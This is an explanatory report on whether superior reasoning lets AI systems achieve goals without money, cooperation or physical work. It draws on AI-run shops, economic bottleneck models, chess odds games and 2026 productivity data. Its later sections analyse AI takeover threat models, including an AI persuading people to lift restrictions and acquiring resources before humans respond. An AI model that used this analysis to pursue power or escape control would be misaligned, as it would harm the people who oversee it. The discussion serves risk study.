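# What Limits AI Systems in Achieving Goals in the World: Reasoning, or Coordination, Persuasion, Resources and Physical Work

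## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly work as agents, which take a series of actions toward a goal with little human direction. How much an agent achieves depends on how well it reasons. It may also depend on things that reasoning alone does not supply: people willing to cooperate, money, legal permission, and someone or something to do the physical work. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much these other things matter, and especially about whether a system that reasoned far better than any human could use that advantage to get them all. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about words, because a popular definition of intelligence settles it without any evidence.

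### What it takes to open a shop

Suppose the goal is to open a shop in a city. Someone has to work out what to sell, where, and at what price. A landlord has to agree to a lease, suppliers have to deliver, and staff have to turn up on the right days. Rent is due before the first sale, and the city requires permits. Someone also has to carry in boxes and fill shelves.

The start-up Andon Labs, which makes its money by testing AI systems on real-world tasks, put an AI agent named Luna in charge of a San Francisco boutique selling games, tote bags and household items. Luna picked the stock and set the prices, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026. Andon Labs leased the shop for three years at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits and gave Luna a budget of $100,000. Two human attendants worked on the shop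 floor and exchanged messages with Luna on Slack, an office chat program.

The case separates five inputs fairly well. *Cognition* is reasoning, planning, prediction and invention, but not the means to carry out a decision. Luna used it to choose stock, and ordering too many kinds of scented candle was a mistake of cognition. *Coordination* is getting many agents, human or artificial, to act on one plan. In a shop this is mostly scheduling staff. Luna once cancelled the planned staffing for a busy weekend period, then reversed the decision after talking to the team. *Persuasion* is changing what people believe or do through communication. Luna offered Felix Johnson, the store lead, $21 an hour, and he persuaded the agent to raise it to $24. *Resources* are money, computing power, accounts, legal standing and access to systems, nearly all of which Andon Labs supplied. *Physical execution*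 is work on matter by people or machines, such as building, repairing, transporting and experimenting. Luna had to ask the staff for this even when it wanted a photograph of its own shop.

People argue about these inputs because one can be turned into another. An owner who persuades a lender gets money and can use it to hire staff for physical work. Fortune (2026) described such a chain at a café that Andon Labs also set up. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent posted the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, with no human in the loop. Such hiring still relies on people. At the San Francisco shop, for instance, Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the pay, so a company backs Luna's job offers.

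This report classifies an input by what it is when the agent uses it, regardless of how the agent got it. A loan counts as a resource once the agent has the money, even if the agent got it through persuasion. Two inputs are hard to classify under any rule. Authority combines the legal standing of an office with the willingness of others to follow its orders, which is coordination. Persuasion involves cognition, because the agent has to compose a pitch and predict how the listener will respond, but its success also depends on who is speaking and what the listener wants. How much persuasive ability comes from better reasoning alone is one of the main points in dispute.

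### Why "the ability to achieve goals" will not do

The best-known definition of intelligence in AI research comes from *Universal Intelligence*, in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They treat intelligence as the result of capacities like reasoning and planning, and do not tie it to any particular set of them.

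If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in the world, then it is enough for achieving them by definition. An agent would count as less intelligent if it failed because it lacked a lease, and as more intelligent if it succeeded because it had inherited money. Someone pressed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the same definition, and in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026) he concedes that he had "basically defined intelligence as power", which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

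This is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter, whose mathematics is more careful than the slogan. Their score for an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, which the definition caps at 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Every agent faces the same environments, which are all those a computer could simulate. A bank balance, a lease or a secret police force is therefore part of μ. Stalin's office would not raise his score, because he would start from the same positions as everyone else.

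So the informal version misleads when people apply it to agents who start from very different places. But the formula does not help with the present question either. π includes skill at persuading and organising as well as skill at proving theorems, and the sum combines them into one number. Nobody can tell from that number whether skill at proving theorems would have been enough alone.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions, several of which are narrower and cover only what the mind contributes. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. The definition of cognition above follows McCarthy, and *intelligence* here means how good an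 agent's cognition is. With that meaning, evidence could show either that intelligence is enough for success or that it isn't.

The narrower sense also needs a standard for good cognition other than success. Cognition is good when it picks the actions most likely to work given the available information. *Universal Intelligence* gives an example in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to them in turn, asking "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" wins the note and each "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes", not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says it to that note. A dim player who has missed the pattern may say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that "Yes" was the most intelligent choice given what the player knew, even though it was not the most successful one.

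### Power as a separate quantity

*Power* is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including when others try to prevent them. The first part of this definition is close to the informal one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), under which an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. The definition includes opposition because arguments about AI risk concern outcomes that people would try to prevent.

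*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". This definition is widely used in technical work and sounds almost identical to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but the two measure different things. Legg and Hutter hold the agent fixed and vary the environment. Turner and colleagues hold the environment and the agent's position in it fixed, assume the agent acts optimally from there, and average over the goals it might have. Power in this sense is a property of the agent's position, so an agent has more of it with money and less when physically restrained.

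In one of the paper's toy examples, every location in a small world has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent stuck at a dead end gets that location's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two locations will pick the better one, and the larger of two random rewards averages 2/3. These averages are the two positions' power on the paper's measure. The agent is equally clever in both positions, but has one more option in the second.

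Power in the ordinary sense requires both available actions and the intelligence to choose among them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) treat agency as depending on intelligence (knowledge and reasoning), how strongly a system pursues goals, and its *affordances*, the range of actions open to it. Their limiting case is a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. They assign this person zero affordances because even a very intelligent person in that condition cannot act on the world. They add that an AI system confined to an isolated computer has more affordances than this, because it can still communicate with its operators.

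*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that few arguments about AI seeking power discuss the notion of power at any length. It cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three meanings of the "disempowerment" of humanity, some of which fall well short of existential catastrophe. It adds that seeking power in Turner and colleagues' sense is compatible with a selfless wish to help people. The outcome that worries people most is better called a *takeover*, meaning that AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse.

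### Today's limits, future limits, and how long they last

"What holds AI systems back?" can mean at least three things: what limits today's systems, what would limit a far more capable system, or how long a given limit would last. Writers often mix these up. An agent's failure to run a café in 2026 is weak evidence about what a much better reasoner could do. Likewise, knowing that no law of physics forbids a feat doesn't help much in predicting whether anyone will manage it within ten years.

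As of late 2026, AI systems do some cognitive work at or beyond the level of the best human specialists. In 2026 OpenAI used AI to construct a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. That October the company released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists both results along with some practical ones. AI systems translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and they found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs.

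The shopkeeping has gone less well. Good Morning America reported that by April 2026 Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and taken $2,000 in sales. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written. An AI-run café in Stockholm was still unprofitable in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café logged fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

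The evidence does not support the conclusion that such systems have all the cognition they need and lack only the other inputs. Andon Labs gave Luna the money, the premises and the permits, and the shop still lost money. Forgetting one's own policy is a failure of memory, which is part of cognition. Axel Backlund, one of the company's founders, told Good Morning America that Luna could do each of the tasks individually but that some "strategic element" might be missing. There is no human comparison, though. Luna estimated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even, and many people paying that rent would have struggled too.

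Writers who discuss systems far more capable than these have to stipulate what they are imagining. A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They hold that such a system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They say that its interfaces with the world and the legal constraints on it will "matter greatly", but they leave both outside their scope.

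The most influential description of this kind comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. "Powerful AI", as Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines it, has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It has every interface open to a person working remotely, including the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable humans, whether to order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions.
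- It works on its own for hours, days or weeks at a time.
- It has no body, but can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of other software may hold them back.
- The copies can work separately or together, as human collaborators would.

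Amodei summarizes his definition as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", but only the first property on his list is purely cognitive. Internet access and the computing power for millions of copies are resources. Copies that work together have coordination, at least among themselves, and superhuman skill at instructing people comes close to persuasion. Anyone who argues from this definition that intelligence would be enough is therefore also assuming resources, coordination and something close to persuasion.

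How long a limit lasts depends on its source. If the law does not let an AI system sign a lease, that limit lasts until a legislature or court changes the rule, although a person willing to sign can get around it in an afternoon. A shortage of robots lasts as long as it takes to build the factories that make them. Some limits are permanent, because no physical machine could finish certain computations.

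### What hangs on the answer

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI depend heavily on what a takeover would require. If superior reasoning is enough to obtain everything else, the estimate depends on whether anyone builds such a system and whether its goals conflict with human ones. If a takeover also needs money, willing people and physical work that reasoning cannot readily obtain, it could fail for lack of any one of them, and people can monitor or withhold each one. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting the actions open to an AI system as one way to reduce the danger, but this would help much less against a system that can persuade people to lift the restrictions. They also separate the probability of losing control, which rises with skills like hacking and deception, from the severity of the event, which rises with abilities like designing biological weapons or controlling robots.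 This distinction is a reason to be less optimistic, because a system that could not hold power permanently might still be able to kill a great many people.

One broad position is that reasoning is enough, because a system far enough ahead of people in cognition could acquire whatever else it needed. The other is that power requires several inputs together, and that more cognition adds little when the others are scarce. Patel holds a version of the second position, arguing that the most powerful people are not the best abstract reasoners. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, since someone can consistently believe that reasoning would be enough for a superintelligence but falls well short for any system likely to exist this decade.

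## What makes one input the bottleneck

The dispute over whether reasoning is enough is about what happens when cognition grows and everything else stays the same. Sometimes success grows too, but sometimes it barely changes because something else has become the *bottleneck*, the input whose increase would raise success most, given the amounts of the others. Economists have standard tools for this problem, which help identify the numbers the dispute depends on but don't settle it.

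### Bottlenecks, requirements and delays

A necessary condition is the bottleneck only while it is missing. Luna's shop in San Francisco could not legally have opened without permits, but Andon Labs had already obtained them. A second set would not have increased sales, while more customers or better-chosen stock might have. Some bottlenecks aren't necessary conditions. A bicycle courier might gain most from a van, even though the courier can deliver parcels without one.

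Unlike other bottlenecks, a delay ends without anyone adding more of an input. If a permit takes three weeks to arrive, a shop with a three-year lease loses about 2 percent of its lease, which hardly matters. The same three weeks could ruin a shop that has to open before Christmas. How much a delay matters depends on the deadline, and in a contest the opponent may set it.

A project that needs 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting, say for cells to grow in a laboratory, lasts 100 days. Thinking ten times faster cuts the 60 days to 6 and the total to 46. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 40 days of waiting, so faster thinking can never make the project more than 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

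The bottleneck changes as thinking gets faster. At first, halving the thinking time saves 30 days and halving the waiting time saves 20, so thinking is the bottleneck. Once thinking is more than one and a half times faster, it takes less time than the 40 days of waiting, and waiting becomes the bottleneck. After the tenfold speed-up, halving the remaining thinking time saves only 3 days.

This assumes that the thinking gets faster but not better. A better scientist might see that half of the experiments are unnecessary, which would cut the waiting to 20 days and the total to 26. Much of the disagreement about AI and science is about how much waiting good judgement can remove.

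### How easily cognition replaces other inputs

For quantities other than time, economists use a *production function*, a formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs. A common one is

Y = [0.5C^r + 0.5R^r]^(1/r).

Y is output, C is cognition and R is everything else. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually restate it as the *elasticity of substitution*, s = 1/(1 − r), which is near zero when the inputs hardly replace each other. Suppose R stays at 1 while C rises from 1 to 100. Output starts at 1 for any elasticity, but its final level depends heavily on the elasticity.

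| Elasticity s | Output at C = 100, R = 1 | Ceiling if C grows forever | Output at C = 100, R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | none | 0 |
| 2 | about 30 | none | 25 |
| infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | none | 50 |

At s = 0, output equals the amount of the scarcer input, so a better recipe can't make a second omelette from the same eggs. At s = 0.5, more cognition can increase output from the same amount of the other input, but only up to a limit. For example, a delivery firm might double its deliveries by planning better routes, but once no van drives an empty mile, more planning doesn't help.

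At s = 1, output has no ceiling, but cognition has to grow a hundredfold for output to grow tenfold. A laboratory might be like this if better-designed experiments kept getting more out of the same equipment. At s = 2, cognition takes over much of what the other inputs used to do, as when a video call replaces a flight or a simulation replaces a crash test. With perfect substitution, a unit of cognition does the same work as a unit of any other input.

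The last column is the most relevant to power. If the elasticity is 1 or less, an agent with only cognition achieves nothing, however well it reasons, but if the elasticity is above 1, cognition alone can be enough. Anyone who claims that intelligence suffices must therefore assume either that the elasticity is high or that an agent always starts with some of the other inputs and can use cognition to get more of them.

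Which input counts as "the input whose increase would raise success most" depends on how the increase is measured. At s = 2, with C at 100 and R at 1, a small extra amount of R adds ten times as much output as the same amount of C, but 1 percent more C adds ten times as much as 1 percent more R. Usually the most sensible comparison is how much spending the next dollar or month on each input would achieve. R also lumps together persuasion, coordination, resources and physical execution, and cognition might replace some of these easily and others hardly at all.

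### Amodei's limits, and ways around them

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests that people should get used to asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence" and compares it to an air force, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much once the planes have run out. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little, and he guesses at five factors that limit it.

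One limit is the speed of the outside world. Nobody can speed up cells or animals, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Another limit is data. Amodei doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's with the existing data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than is possible today. People also impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, which Amodei thinks have held back technologies that work, such as nuclear power. Physical laws also set limits, such as the speed of light.

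Only the physical laws are absolute limits. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but over time he expects that it "increasingly routes around" them. For example, biologists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or reformers might make clinical trials less bureaucratic. In the formula, this means the elasticity is low in the short run and higher in the long run.

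Getting around a limit takes time and other inputs. Suppose a new laboratory method would cut the 40 days of waiting to 10, but takes 60 days to develop. Developing it first saves time overall only for someone with three or more projects to run in turn. The speed at which intelligence gets around its limits therefore depends partly on how many tasks share the same limit. Amodei calls the speed and order of these changes the key question.

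Amodei's best evidence that the returns are high comes from biology. A tiny number of researchers, often the same people, make the discoveries that matter most, which suggests skill more than luck. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to realise what it could do. He infers that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The CRISPR case is good evidence, but the repeated success of a few people is weaker, because a scientist with one famous discovery also finds it easier to get money, equipment and students for the next.

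Amodei counts laws and the need to avoid harming people as one of the five limiting factors because an AI with good values would respect them. This factor works differently in an analysis of risk, because a system with bad values would have no such reason to hold back. The limit would then be whatever people could do to stop it.

### A model in which intelligence saturates

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labour economist Ioana Marinescu build a similar idea into a model of a whole economy. The model starts with *effectors*, physical things that act on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel. Intelligence reduces waste in the use of effectors, and once nothing is wasted, more intelligence adds nothing. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player, who could not reach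 every ball even with an infinitely smart brain.

Their economy has two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything a person could do remotely. The physical sector covers whatever requires someone or something to be there, including work that takes plenty of thought, such as surgery and classroom teaching, so the split only roughly matches the one between cognition and everything else. Persuasion, for example, belongs to the intelligence sector when it happens by email and to the physical sector when a lawyer addresses a jury in a courtroom. Each sector uses workers and its own kind of capital. AI replaces workers in a growing share of intelligence tasks, and those workers move to physical jobs. A production function like the one above combines the output of the two sectors.

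Whether one input becomes the bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between the sectors, which Kording and Marinescu set at 0.6. Nobody has measured it directly, so they borrow an estimate of how easily capital and labour replace each other in American manufacturing. They also hold physical capital fixed in their main simulations, because AI is getting cheaper much faster than anything else. By their figures, the price of an AI task halves roughly every six months, while the average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from over $100,000 to about $20,000.

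With an elasticity below 1, output levels off no matter how fast AI grows. Wages depend on whether the stock of AI grows. If it stays fixed while AI takes over more and more tasks, wages first rise and then fall, because displaced workers crowd into physical jobs. If it doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. When Kording and Marinescu raise the elasticity to 1.33, output and wages can eventually grow without limit.

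A plateau can still be very high. In their formula, the ceiling depends heavily on the weight of the physical sector. Weights of 0.35, 0.2 and 0.1 put the ceiling at roughly 5, 11 and 32 times the output of an economy whose sectors are evenly matched. An economy that levelled off at eleven times its starting output would be almost unrecognisable, even though it would have saturated in their sense. They chose their main value, 0.2, to illustrate a pattern in wages and did not estimate it from data.

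As evidence for saturation, they point out that information technology added no more than one percentage point a year to growth at its peak, even though computing power was growing exponentially. They also cite Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found that Danish workers with chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), whose 2024 American survey implies a saving of 1.4 percent across the working-age population. Those studies came before the agents of 2026, and small gains also fit other explanations, such as slow adoption or AI that wasn't very good yet.

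A more basic objection is that AI might produce the missing input. One reader replied to Kording that robots may be held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, and that the hardware is already good enough. In that case, better AI would speed up physical work almost as much as it speeds up reasoning. Output could then rise a great deal even if the elasticity never changed. In the earlier formula with s = 0.5 and C = 100, output is about 2 when R is 1. If the extra cognition also raises R to 10, output is about 18. If R stays at 1 and new technology raises the elasticity to 2, output is about 30.

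Kording and Marinescu accept that progress may turn physical tasks into virtual ones and so raise the elasticity. To account for robots, they suggest renaming the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" and keeping the model as it is. The plateau then remains as long as some necessary work can be done only by people. But the ceiling rises as that work shrinks, which removes most of the reassurance that saturation offered. Their model is best read as describing a period in which the supply of physical inputs grows slowly, but it does not show how long that period would last.

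### Chess with missing pieces

Chess, unlike the economic models, has a measured exchange rate between skill and resources. When players of very different strength want a fair game, the stronger one can give odds, which means starting without some pieces. Elo ratings measure skill. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent over a series of games.

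*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* tests how many extra pieces an amateur needs against a superhuman program. The amateur is the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, and the program is Stockfish 14, rated about 3549. Those ratings give titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without two bishops, titotal won about half of a handful of games, so two bishops made up for a gap of about 2,450 rating points. titotal needed about fifty games to win once when Stockfish lacked only a rook, and lost every time when it lacked only a knight.

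titotal won by trading pieces. titotal began with 39 points against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent, by the usual count in which a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one. Once all the bishops and knights had been traded, the count was 27 to 18, a lead of 50 percent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources that makes the task too hard, no matter how high the intelligence. This is certainly true in chess, since a lone king cannot give checkmate.

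Stockfish, though, was built to find the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes, and against that opponent a side without a queen loses whatever it plays. The open-source project Leela Chess Zero has produced programs that train specifically for odds games. They learn from a model of how people play and exploit the mistakes people tend to make, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. They also avoid even trades where they can. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run them, explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

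These programs have done far better. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest players at fast chess, lost 14 to 2 to Leela in a blitz match that Leela played without a knight. In blitz, each side has a few minutes for the whole game. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* reports that other players in the world's top 50 had done worse, scoring 4 percent in 80 games. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura also lost 9.5 to 4.5 when Leela played without a rook, and only drew an even faster match when it played without a queen.

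*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, March 2026) described a $300 prize for the first strong player to outscore a version of the Leela chess engine that gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz, won by 20 games to 14.

Time is also a resource. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes games in which strong players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The article estimates that playing slow chess instead of blitz is worth about 600 rating points to a person at these odds, and that a player rated about 2400 would break even with Leela in slow chess. In blitz, a person needs to be nearly that strong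 to break even when Leela plays without its queen. titotal, rated 1100, won 90 percent of games against Stockfish when it played without its queen. The clock may explain part of this difference, but much of it probably comes from Leela being better than Stockfish at playing from behind.

In chess, resources such as pieces are also worth more to a player with the skill to use them. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points for players near the level of an international master, about 600 in games between him and his students, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway.

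Leela's online record probably overstates its strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning stop or switch to harder odds, while people who lose keep trying. The organised matches are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion as the online record.

It is hard to say how far any of this applies outside chess. titotal lists several advantages that the more intelligent side would have in the real world but not in chess, including secret information, many more possible strategies, new technology and betrayal. But the real imbalance could also be much larger than a queen, since an AI system that people caught early would still depend on them for electricity and servers. Leela also learned in a game with exact rules, where it could lose any number of practice games without consequence, while a system attempting a takeover could not practise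 against real governments and start again after each defeat. The chess results show that skill can make up for far more missing material than one amateur's games against Stockfish suggested, but they can't be used to calculate how far skill would offset other disadvantages.

### Cognitive ability and the economy in 2026

In 2026 the cognitive ability of AI systems rose very fast, while the supply of most other inputs grew at its usual pace. If cognition had been the economy's bottleneck, and firms could have used more of it immediately, output should have jumped.

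Shortly after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem that mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years, the economist Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that the world "remains much the same". Slightly more people worked in long-distance trucking than a decade earlier. Smith contrasts two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance and other frictions, while the AI researcher François Chollet suspects that intelligence itself brings diminishing returns.

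Smith takes Chollet's idea seriously but thinks AI could still raise productivity enormously, because it has advantages other than being smarter. Firms can build more of it whenever they like, which they can't do with people. AI could also collect *tacit knowledge*, skill that people have not written down and often cannot put into words. His example is the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says not even the people at Zeiss know exactly how they do it. AI connected to cameras and sensors might learn such techniques, test small changes and spread the ones that work. It might also use patterns in nature or society that are too complicated for any person to state, as language models already do with grammar and style.

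AI could plausibly raise output in these ways without much better reasoning. But they work by supplying what reasoning lacks, and they require data centres, sensors, robots and experiments, which take time and money to set up.

The most recent productivity figures are slightly better than Smith's description suggests. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in December, reports that American output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But a single quarter means little, and Newsroom America had carried a first estimate of 3.6 percent for that quarter and 1.4 percent for the one before. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity rose 2.4 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

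Productivity growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, but that period began almost three years before ChatGPT was released. Manufacturing productivity has barely grown since 2007, and it fell by 0.1 percent over the latest year. This weakness would fit a bottleneck in physical work, but its cause probably predates capable AI.

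The figures are good evidence against the view that a sharp rise in cognition quickly produces a sharp rise in output, but weak evidence about the long run, because a time lag would look the same as a bottleneck at this stage. Kording and Marinescu list several causes of lag, including investment, training and institutional inertia, and firms had had the strongest models of 2026 for only a few months. The history of computing fits both explanations. The lag was long, since computers improved exponentially for decades before their contribution to growth peaked in the 1990s and 2000s, but even at the peak that contribution was only about one percentage point a year.

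Later evidence could show whether lag or a bottleneck is the main problem. If it is lag, gains should continue even if AI stops improving, and firms that have reorganised around AI should pull far ahead of other firms. If it is a bottleneck, the reorganised firms should find work piling up at some other stage, and whatever is scarce there should become more expensive.

Human labour showed little sign of becoming the scarce input in 2026. Hourly pay rose only 0.7 percent over the year after inflation, and workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures are averages over all kinds of work, so they could hide shortages in particular trades. Kording and Marinescu suggest a more specific indicator, the share of workers in physical jobs, which should rise as AI takes over other work. From estimates by Hampole and colleagues (2025), they infer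 that this share had changed little or even fallen. This is mild evidence for lag, since AI had apparently not yet taken over enough work to push people into physical jobs.

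## The argument that superior reasoning is enough

The view that reasoning is enough is much older than today's AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop it. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book, suggests that human brain power is the main thing limiting how fast civilization develops. Neither of them sets the argument out in numbered steps, but it goes roughly like this:

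1. Someone who thinks well enough can obtain every other input.
2. An AI system could think far better than any human or institution.
3. It could obtain those inputs before humans noticed or could respond.
4. Therefore reasoning is the constraint that matters.

The argument concerns what a system could do. Whether the system would want to do it is a separate dispute, which the philosopher David Thorstad discusses in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it.

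Every version of the argument also assumes that the system starts with at least a computer to run on and a person to talk to. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's reconstruction of the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book, goes further and assumes the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resource on earth under its control. Assuming physical means concedes much of the opposing view that reasoning alone is not enough.

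### Money and guns as products of thought

People sometimes object that intelligence is no match for a gun, or for money. Yudkowsky (2006) replies that human intelligence produced both. Humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, but they beat lions and wolves with weapons they invented. He argues that enthusiasm, social skill and musical talent, which also help people succeed, are products of the brain too, and that this is why chief executives are humans and not chimpanzees. He thinks the difference in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human.

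Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they use "intelligence" to mean what separates humans from mice rather than what separates nerds from jocks. It includes whatever lets an orator move a crowd to tears and a soldier aim a rifle.

This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a superintelligence as brilliant but awkward with people, but it makes premise 2 harder to defend even as it makes premise 1 easier. If intelligence covers everything a human brain does, it includes the ability to win over a crowd, but then an AI system has to outdo people at oratory as well as mathematics to count as more intelligent. If intelligence means only reasoning and planning, AI systems have already passed the best people at some of it, but someone still has to show that reasoning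 and planning bring in supporters and money. The argument is sound only if all its premises are true under the same meaning of intelligence.

The history of guns and money has another weakness as evidence. It shows that these inputs ultimately came from thinking, but not how much of them one thinker can get, or how quickly, when other people already own them and want to keep them. Humanity invented money, but no individual did, and a castaway who understands banking perfectly still has no money. An AI system is better placed than a castaway, since it starts out among people who will pay for its work.

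### Humans and chimpanzees

The closest thing the argument has to a historical precedent is the comparison between humans and apes. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's book, uses the example of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Human brains differ fairly modestly from ape brains, yet humans are enormously more powerful. Another modest increase in intelligence might therefore bring another enormous gain in power.

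That argument extrapolates from one case. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who points out that brains had grown far more before humans appeared, with no such effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse, but elephants do not rule over mice. Davis asks why the step from humans to a supercomputer should resemble the step from mice to humans rather than the one from mice to elephants.

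The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different account of why humans became dominant. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that individual humans are not clever enough to survive on intelligence alone and depend on skills and customs that groups have built up over many generations. Some of his best evidence comes from lost explorers. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, partly because they ate a local plant without preparing it properly. They had normal human brains but lacked the local culture that let Aboriginal people live well in the same place. Henrich also cites experiments in which toddlers did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving space and quantity, and were far ahead mainly at learning from others.

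The last 20,000 years also support Henrich's account. One member of the reading group pointed out that human brains changed little in that time, while technology went from stone tools to fusion bombs. Another replied that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. So human brains did bring some early advantage, which may itself have been a talent for passing on knowledge, but most of humanity's power came later, from accumulated knowledge.

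If Henrich is right, we should not expect an AI system to gain as large an advantage over people as people gained over apes. Part of the human advantage came from sharing knowledge and working together in the millions, whereas apes have very little culture and cooperate only in small groups. An AI system would not have that same advantage over people, who already do both.

Defenders of the argument can reply that AI systems inherit human culture by learning from an enormous store of human writing. Bostrom notes that each new copy of an artificial mind can start with everything its predecessors knew, whereas a person needs about twenty years of upbringing and school. Copies might also cooperate better than people, because they could share goals and exchange information very quickly. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because one system could show another its code without proving that the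 code controls what it does. Human writing also leaves out a lot of practical skill. Burke and Wills, for instance, lacked a manual skill that their neighbours had.

The reply still implies that AI systems could be dangerous, but it no longer supports the conclusion that superior reasoning is enough. If AI systems became powerful because they inherited a culture, copied themselves and worked together unusually well, then knowledge and coordination would explain their success. An AI system that merely reasoned better, without these advantages, might struggle like a very clever explorer who doesn't know how to survive in the desert.

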